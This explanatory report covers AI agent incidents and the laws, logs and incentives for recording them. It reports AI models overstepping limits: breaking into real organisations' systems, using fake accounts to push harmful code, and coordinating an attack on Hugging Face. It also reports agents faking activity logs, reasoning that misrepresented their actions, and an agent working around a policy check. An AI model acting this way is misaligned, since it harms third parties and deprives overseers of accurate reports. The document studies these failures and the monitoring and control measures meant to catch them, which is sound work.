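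The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had meanwhile found the same behaviour by accident. It gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer to accept harmful code, though AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

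| Evidence | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds, several models | Entering a real organisation's systems | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, several models | Entering a real organisation's systems | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations | 21% |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's recreated conditions | Severely harmful action in a simulation | 82% |

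Anthropic attaches several cautions to the 82%. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give a lower rate. The definition of severe harm was broad, and included faking an identity or deceiving a person as well as breaking into a system. The test environment was also a simulation, and in every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had stated that the environment, or at least the people in it, was not real. It had been wrong about that in the original incident.

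Most importantly, Anthropic does not know how often customers' work produces these conditions. If they arose in one task in a thousand, and the agent did harm in 82% of those tasks, it would do harm this way in about 1 in 1,200 tasks overall. If they arose in one task in a million, the rate would be about 1 in 1.2 million. The test provides no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth. It is much more useful for comparing models, because each faced the same kind of scenario and the gap between 82% and 33% is far too wide to be due to chance.

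According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, the lower rates might not hold in real use.

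The behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs that an agent could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5's result makes it harder to dismiss the incidents as the result of telling a model to attack something.

### What the audits before release had missed

Before releasing its models, Anthropic audits them for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Those audits had given no warning of anything this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, conditions that were both present in the later incidents. Anthropic has added such exercises to its standard tests.

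Anthropic's alignment test scores had also failed to settle a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. The version without this training scored slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much easier to use, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that removing the training was a mistake and probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. The average score alone couldn't show whether the small drop was noise or a real decline in safety.

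### Running a transcript again

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) According to Anthropic, Claude was wrong about its surroundings because its instructions were wrong. The company was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the most recent of the three it examined, stopped on its own after realising that its target was real.

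By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming the models' reasoning and their willingness to cause harm. In September it said the models' reasoning was biased because they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and that they were reckless because they continued a task that might hurt somebody. It also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

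Much of the new evidence came from re-running the models. Investigators cut a transcript off at a chosen point, sometimes changed what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. They then counted how often it still took the harmful action, so a single record could yield a rate. Doctors reviewing a death can't do this because they can't restart the operation with one fact changed.

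The internal research model's decision to stop looked much less reassuring once investigators re-ran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company. It backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic adds that it might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if its decisions were closely linked, it could have carried on indefinitely. The July report had drawn too much from one lucky outcome, although the original transcript was accurate.

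Re-running also separated causes that looked alike in the transcripts. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, investigators added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model then said that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped taking the original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

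Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged for the company's system to take part. In unaltered re-runs, it acted against that system 69% of the time, and extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were limited to reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer rules about scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident. Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. A reminder of the rules stopped it in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

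These experiments are limited because another Claude model often had to invent the results of the agent's actions, AI graders counted the outcomes, and each re-run began with a transcript in which the agent might already have been misbehaving. As Anthropic says, the comparisons between altered and unaltered transcripts are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### The agent's account of itself

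Mythos 5's written reasoning conflicted with the automatic log of its actions and results. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model the results from the incident one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet.

This does not prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no attempt to hide its actions and no sign that it knew its reasoning was misleading. Tools for reading the model's internal state suggested that it may have had doubts it did not write down, but the company calls those results weak. When investigators simply asked, the model admitted 13% of the time that its actions might do real harm, but this rose to 27% when they said the answer was private.

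The automatic log was more reliable than the rest of the transcript, as it was with Shipman's backdated notes. A reviewing model that relied on the agent's stated reasons would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the four. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring.

Anthropic found that its staff had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for too long. More recently, it has added monitors that run during tests. If an agent probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, they block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic says these monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the four incidents, though it tested them on cases it already knew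 about.

### METR's investigation

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. After an initial search of its own tests, METR said at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in them (METR, 2026).

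Even when investigators have wide access, the public may not get much detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on a different subject, could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was able to disclose that the company had done this. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had nothing removed, but it was based only on the company's own report.

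Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can examine it without waiting for METR. In July, Anthropic said it could not yet release the other transcripts without exposing the organisations that Claude had broken into.

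## What AI laws require developers to count, log and report

Anthropic searched its transcripts and published its findings voluntarily, but several laws now require companies to produce safety evidence about AI. These laws range from a New York City rule that requires one set of ratios a year from employers to a European rule that requires automatic logs of individual events.

### New York City's bias audits

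New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose among job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women:

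impact ratio for women = 22% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.73

US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool.

The ratio might result from which jobs men and women applied for, rather than from how the tool treats them. Suppose the employer has two vacancies, one where the tool advances half of all applicants and one where it advances a tenth. If 500 of the men but only 300 of the women apply for the first job, and everyone else applies for the second, the totals are exactly as above even though the tool advances men and women at the same rate within each job. A ratio of 1 can also mislead, because it can combine a job where the tool favours men with one where it favours women. The city's rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, which makes the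 ratio even less informative about any one of them.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city reads this narrowly, covering a tool only if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. Each employer decides whether its tool meets that test. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that has decided it is exempt from one that uses no such tool or one that is ignoring the law. Employers with bad ratios have the most reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published ratios probably look better than the full set would.

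In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The low number is not surprising, since applicants rejected by a tool may never learn that the employer used one.

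### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires much more detailed evidence, but only for uses of AI it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how it works. Both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A national authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives its reasons, but the public has no right to see them.

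The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. Anthropic found the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 in August, about seven months later. The Act's high-risk rules would not have applied to that test, but a company that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted the evidence.

The Act also lets providers decide most of what a log contains. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem this can cause. If an agent needs a user's approval before it sends an email, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell whether the agent obeyed, however many events the log contains. The same problem arises if a log records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the result. In another of the paper's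 examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a human to approve the second version. A log that shows only the successful email would hide that the agent may have been working around the check.

Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for disrupted critical infrastructure.

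Most of these requirements are not yet in effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules because, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervision. The law firm VdA says the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

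Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful of these models must already track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties would probably apply to the hypothetical database agent only through the model inside it, because managing a company's databases is not usually a high-risk use. The agent's developer might therefore have no duty under the Act to log individual deletions.

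### Agents that work through several companies

Suppose an employer uses an AI agent for hiring. One company sells the agent, another runs the language model inside it, and a third provides a background-check tool that the agent calls. The agent rejects an applicant because the tool confused her with another person. The employer's log contains a rejection, the agent company's log contains a low score, and the background-check company's log contains an accurate report on that other person.

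The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control, but it does not require all three companies to use the same identifier for the task, so an investigator would have to match the records by time and content. US regulators had this problem with stock orders until the Consolidated Audit Trail required brokers to report each other's order identifiers. It is also unclear under the Act who counts as the provider if the agent chose the background-check tool on its own during the task.

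Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that rules such as the AI Act assume each decision has an identifiable maker and is made at an identifiable point. He lists six kinds of information that an investigator needs to reconstruct a decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. By his assessment, a system of fixed rules provides five of the six automatically, while a system of agents that delegate to each other provides none of them fully. He used his own criteria and did not measure real systems, and a company could design its agents to record more. But his diagnosis fits the hiring example, where every company has an accurate log and none of the logs explains the rejection.

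### Incident reports in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws aimed at the most capable models. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March, takes effect in January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

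Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which largely follows California's definitions, lists four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage;
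- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
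| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Official summary | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives California's reporting deadlines, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives New York's. In New York, the time limit starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its decision about whether one has.

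An incident report is a minimal per-decision record. It must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer does not have to attach a transcript. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, and New York's office will publish only combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The reports do not have to include a denominator, so readers will not be able to turn these totals into failure rates.

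The definitions also leave out most precursors. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone be hurt or that the damage be enormous. If the database agent sent a thousand delete commands to the wrong databases and a permission check blocked them all, the developer would not have to report them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board, 700 of them joined the attack, and some faked parts of their own activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

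Nobody had died and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. Faking logs looks like the deception in the fourth. The agents were taking a test, but the law exempts only tests designed to produce the deception, and this one measured hacking skill. It is harder to tell whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53 the developer judges this first, and if it decides the episode did not, it does not have to tell the state that it considered the matter.

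Every law of this kind has the same weakness. Carmakers decide whether a collision meets the federal crash-reporting criteria, and New York employers decide whether their hiring tool needs an audit. When California receives no reports, it cannot tell whether no incidents occurred, nobody looked for them, or a developer read the definition narrowly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before SB 53 took effect that the law provided no systematic way to check compliance and left the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

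OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that the state needs fuller incident reports and stronger outside assessment. The easiest change is to lower the reporting threshold so that developers must report every successful escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. That rule would have covered both this incident and Anthropic's, but it would still depend on the developer finding the escape and describing it honestly.

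### Logs that reveal tampering

One way to reduce this dependence is to make logs hard to alter. In a hash-chained log, a program calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry 57 = hash(entry 57, fingerprint of entry 56)

If someone later edits entry 20, its fingerprint changes, which changes the fingerprint of entry 21 and every later one. An inspector who recalculates the fingerprints will see that they no longer match the recorded ones. The program can also sign entries with a secret key so outsiders can check which system produced them.

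Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by such a system, Aegis, which intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed, chained record. Across 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, an agent that takes 100 actions would lose less than a second in total, so speed is not a good reason to refuse to keep such logs. These figures do not cover the storage the records need or the work of reading them.

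The rule-checking part has less evidence behind it. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent at 95% confidence with a miss rate of up to about 6% on such attacks. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. If those errors were independent, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions per task would have at least one stopped in about 70% of its tasks.

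Hash chains cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. A developer that holds the key could also rewrite the entire chain, unless it regularly gives the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company. The log should come from software that the agent cannot control. Shipman's backdated notes failed to protect him because he could not alter his computer's log. OpenAI's agents, however, faked parts of their logs.

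If the logs are missing, investigators can reconstruct only part of what happened. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with every agent's identifier removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. The method also can't establish whether an agent broke a rule, only which agent wrote a passage.

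### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers when they deal with other systems. A website's operator would then know that a visitor was an AI agent, and which one. In the hiring example, the agent could send the same task number to the model company and the background-check tool. An investigator could use that number to join the three logs.

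Identifiers would also help people tell when one agent has started another. Chan and colleagues warn that there is currently no good way to do this. Identifiers would help less against an agent that is trying to hide. An agent that breaks into a server can omit its identifier, and the victim would then have to find out who was responsible in the usual way. Websites could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but an agent can pretend to be a person. The proposal is therefore most useful for ordinary accidents that involve no deception.

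### Outsiders who choose what to read

Neither kind of technology determines who judges whether an incident is serious. A more direct remedy is to let outsiders read a sample of the cases the developer decided not to report. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 400 serious-looking events in a year and the developer reports four. If it wrongly dismissed 20 of the other 396, or about 5%, an outside reviewer who reads 60 of the 396 at random has roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 20. Reading 60 transcripts takes a few days, and a developer that expects this check has a reason to report borderline cases.

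The method works because the monitors have already narrowed the search. Sixty transcripts drawn at random from an archive of 100 million would almost certainly contain nothing of interest. Because the review depends on the monitors, the reviewer also needs to test them, for instance by planting known failures in the archive.

Outsiders have so far had to accept the developer's conditions. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model that reviewed the activity came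 from the same family as one of the attacking models, so it may have overlooked the same things.

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 does not. In August 2026 the legislature passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. Certification could exclude verifiers that are incompetent or beholden to developers, but a certified organisation still needs the right to choose which records it reads.

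Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside AI laboratories. This would give a legal basis to what METR and Transluce now do by agreement. An evaluator on the premises could see incidents that a company decides not to report, but could tell the government about them only if the law allowed this without the company's approval. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated earlier would have let evaluators work without a licence, which would have made it easier for a laboratory to pick a lenient evaluator.

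### Users' conversations

All of these remedies require somebody to keep records. An agent's transcript usually includes what its user wrote, which may be a medical question, a draft contract or a complaint about an employer. An agent with access to a mailbox also records messages from people who never agreed to use it. Chan and colleagues note that a company running an agent may choose not to store what users type, for privacy reasons. Stored conversations can leak, and courts and governments can demand them.

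The objection is stronger here than it was for share trading, where regulators removed customers' names and kept a code, because removing the name from a conversation often does not hide who wrote it. A company can instead store the agent's actions for longer than the conversation, or delete the text and keep only its fingerprint. If a user produces a copy of the conversation, the fingerprint can show whether it is genuine.

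A record of an agent's actions is enough to identify many failures. A log of commands would show that the database agent deleted a customer's data, and the automatic record of Mythos 5's actions was more reliable than its written reasoning. But a deletion the customer asked for looks the same in such a log as one the agent decided on by itself, and telling them apart requires the conversation.

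## How the evidence changes a developer's decision to deploy an agent

A developer that keeps detailed records pays to store and read them, and may create evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit. It might keep them anyway, take more care or hold the agent back, depending on what each choice would cost. Invented costs and earnings for the hypothetical database agent can illustrate this.

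### The choice for the database agent

Suppose deploying the agent for 100 million tasks earns its developer $5 million before any spending on safety. Without added safeguards, the agent will destroy about 100 databases. For $2 million, the developer can add safeguards that cut this to 10. The developer pays $100,000 in compensation for each failure that somebody traces to it and nothing for the others.

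A customer who loses data may not know whether the agent, an employee or a faulty disk caused the loss, and a published failure rate won't help them find out. Suppose customers can trace 5% of failures to their cause when they have only aggregate statistics, and 60% when they have a record of each action.

| Developer's expected profit | Aggregate statistics (5% traced) | Per-decision records (60% traced) |
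|---|---|---|
| Deploy without extra care | $4.5 million | loss of $1 million |
| Deploy with care costing $2 million | $2.95 million | $2.4 million |
| Deploy with care costing $6 million | loss of $1.05 million | loss of $1.6 million |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 |

With aggregate statistics, the developer does best by deploying carelessly. With records, careless deployment loses money, so the developer takes care. If care costs $6 million instead of $2 million, a developer with records does not deploy at all, while one with aggregate statistics deploys carelessly and still makes $4.5 million.

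The records do not have to be perfect. Care prevents 90 failures, so it pays when:

share of failures traced × 90 × $100,000 > cost of care

For care costing $2 million, the share has to exceed about 22%. Careless deployment becomes unprofitable once customers can trace half of the failures.

Testing before release would not have the same effect. The careless version has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 test runs without a failure, and the careful version has a 99.9% chance, so passing the test does not reward a developer for spending $2 million on the careful version.

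Sometimes the developer should not deploy the agent. If each failure does $100,000 of damage and the agent is worth only the $5 million that customers pay, spending $6 million on care and still causing $1 million of damage would be a net loss of $2 million. But customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If they gained another $4 million, careful deployment would produce a net benefit of $2 million overall, but the developer would still refuse because it does not receive the extra gain. Even then, not deploying is better than the careless deployment that aggregate statistics would encourage, which would do $10 million of damage to produce $9 million of value.

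### If keeping records is optional

A developer that can choose whether to keep records would earn $4.5 million by deploying carelessly without them, or $2.4 million by deploying carefully with them. It will choose the careful option only if the expected penalty for a missing record exceeds the $2.1 million difference. If inspectors check only one developer in ten, the fine must exceed $21 million.

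California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too low to deter the developer here, even if the state were certain to catch it. Withdrawing permission to operate is a stronger threat, as it was for Cruise. Customers could also refuse to buy an agent without records, but one customer's refusal will not matter much if others are willing to buy.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

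The example assumes that the developer can pay for the damage. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. They may therefore take too little care, or start a dangerous activity that they should have avoided.

Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and L the loss an accident would cause. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm that maximises expected profit and has assets y, less than L, instead minimises x + p(x)y. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and if they are small enough it takes none.

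Suppose the database agent also has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster during its deployment, and spending $2 million on care would reduce this to 0.1%. Care would prevent $9 million of expected damage. But a developer with $50 million in assets would save only 0.9% of $50 million, or $450,000, even if investigators were certain to trace the disaster to it. Care would be worth the money only to a developer with more than about $222 million to lose. Better evidence after the disaster can't solve this problem, because a developer can't lose more than it has.

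Records help mainly by revealing precursors to a disaster in time to prevent it. At the earlier rate of one misdirected delete command per thousand tasks, the careless version of the agent would produce about 100,000 blocked commands over 100 million tasks. Suppose the careful version produces a tenth as many. A customer who reads the log can suspend the agent before a disaster happens. A regulator could charge $25 for each blocked command, which would cost the careless developer about $2.5 million and the careful one $250,000. The difference is more than the cost of care, and the payments are small enough for a firm with modest assets to make. The developer would then have a reason to stop recording blocked commands, so the log would have to come from software that the developer cannot secretly change.

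Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less than proper care. A firm that takes proper care then avoids liability altogether, instead of only making an accident less likely. In the example, this reduces the assets needed to make care worthwhile only slightly, from $222 million to $200 million. A negligence rule also requires a court to find out how much care the developer took, which is hard without records.

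### Arguments for watching less

Holmström's informativeness principle implies that an employer should use any free signal that adds information about a worker's effort. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found an exception when workers care about looking competent and the employer cannot commit to a long-term contract that rewards results. The employer still benefits from seeing the results of workers' decisions, but seeing the decisions themselves can make workers conform.

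Prat's abstract worked example could describe an engineer who has to repair a faulty agent. The fault is equally likely to be in the model or in the software around it, and the engineer is equally likely to be able or weak. An able engineer always recognises a fault in the model but can only guess when the fault is in the software. A weak engineer guesses every time. Nobody, including the engineer, knows whether this engineer is able or weak.

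If managers see only whether the repair worked, the engineer does best by following their own diagnosis, which is right 5/8 of the time. If managers also see which part the engineer repaired, repairing the model looks competent, because able engineers diagnose model faults more often than weak ones do. An engineer who suspects the software will repair the model anyway, because repairing the software when the model was at fault would prove that they were weak. Every engineer then repairs the model and is right only half the time, and managers learn nothing about who is able.

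*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* finds a similar effect in a model of committees. When outsiders can see everything, members vote for their first opinion rather than the conclusion the discussion supports. Less able members do this even if they now believe that opinion was wrong. A company that publishes its release committee's full discussions might therefore get worse decisions.

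These are good reasons not to record every tentative opinion of a developer's staff, but weaker reasons not to record what an AI agent does. Prat's alternative is to judge people by their results, and a failure that happens once in a million tasks will rarely appear in an agent's results before release.

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) gives a different reason for knowing less, which is that easier access to information about performance can make a threat less credible. Suppose a customer threatens to drop any developer whose agent destroys a database. The customer may carry out the threat if it sees only the loss, but it will want to keep the developer if the transcript shows that a generally good developer was unlucky. The developer expects this forgiveness and takes less care. Excusing bad luck improved the contract in Holmström's repairman example, but there the owner could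 commit to the terms in advance. A fixed legal penalty would restore some of that commitment, though it would sometimes punish bad luck.

Records can also favour large firms, because some costs do not shrink with the size of the business. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the database developer's customers. It would earn $500,000 and, without care, cause 10 failures. If care still costs $2 million, the rival cannot afford it. With 60% of failures traced, deploying without care would lose the rival $100,000, so it would leave the market even though its technology is just as good. If care cost a small firm only a tenth as much, it would make the same choice as the large one.

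Some of these costs are substantial, as the Consolidated Audit Trail's budget showed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI uses for development, which makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market. Small developers could buy monitoring as a service, which would spread the fixed cost over many firms.

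### Records as evidence in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Later that year the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The case was not about safety, but it shows that an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain stored conversations, including those of people uninvolved in the dispute.

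Conversations can also be the main evidence of harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint quotes his conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that the company's automated screen had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI disputes liability. An allegation that a company had warning of harm is more damaging than a claim that it had none, so a developer's lawyers might prefer that the developer never screen conversations.

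*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that companies and their cyber insurers already suppress the findings of some investigations, because a report written to prevent another incident can also prove negligence in the one investigated.

Records can also help a careful developer. If the database developer can prove that it took proper care, and a negligence rule then frees it from liability, its profit with records rises from $2.4 million to $3 million. That is slightly more than it would earn from careful deployment with aggregate statistics, but less than from careless deployment.

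Aviation and medicine protect some safety reports so that people will write them. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection excludes crimes and accidents.

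A 2005 American law lets hospitals send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations without making those analyses available to people who sue, but it does not protect the patient's original medical record. The same distinction would suit AI agents. Injured customers could still obtain the transcript, but not the developer's candid analysis of what went wrong. Protecting the transcripts as well would bring the share of traced failures back towards 5% and make careless deployment profitable again.

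Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's incident reporting system. They doubt that developers would voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and they also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. They also cite as a model the Closed Claims Project, which studies insurers' files on malpractice claims in anaesthesia. They say the resulting safety measures helped to reduce deaths sharply and to lower premiums.

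### What insurers of AI agents want to see

Insurance could make a developer with few assets pay in advance for the harm it might cause, but such a developer has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would go toward damages the injurer could never have paid. A government can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. A government can also require firms to own a minimum amount of assets, but this can shut out some firms that ought to operate.

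Trout, whose employer insures AI agents, and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask for evidence including logs of tests before deployment, logs of incidents afterwards, procedures for reporting near misses, and figures on how often human supervisors override the agent. They also recommend examining which tools and data the agent can reach and how the developer can return to an earlier version.

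Insurers would use aggregate statistics and per-decision records at different times. Trout and colleagues suggest basing the premium partly on summary scores, including the results of repeated tests in which experts try to make the agent fail. After a loss, a claims adjuster needs the log of inputs, outputs and tool calls to find out what happened and whether the policy covers it.

They propose this pricing formula:

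premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, and exposure is the amount of use. The system and sector factors raise or lower the price based on the agent's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation factor accounts for the possibility that many customers will make claims at once.

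For the database agent, suppose all three factors are 1, the profit margin is 20% and the policy pays for every failure. Care costs $2 million and lowers the premium from $12.5 million to $1.25 million. If the insurer can verify care, the careful developer can pay its premium and still make $1.75 million, while the careless one cannot afford to deploy. If the insurer cannot verify care, it has to expect 100 failures and charge both developers $12.5 million, so neither deploys.

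Insurers already reward precautions in other fields, such as through telematics discounts for drivers. Trout and colleagues write that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Fortune (2025) describes a similar plan for AI agents, in which developers could get better terms if their agents pass an independent audit.

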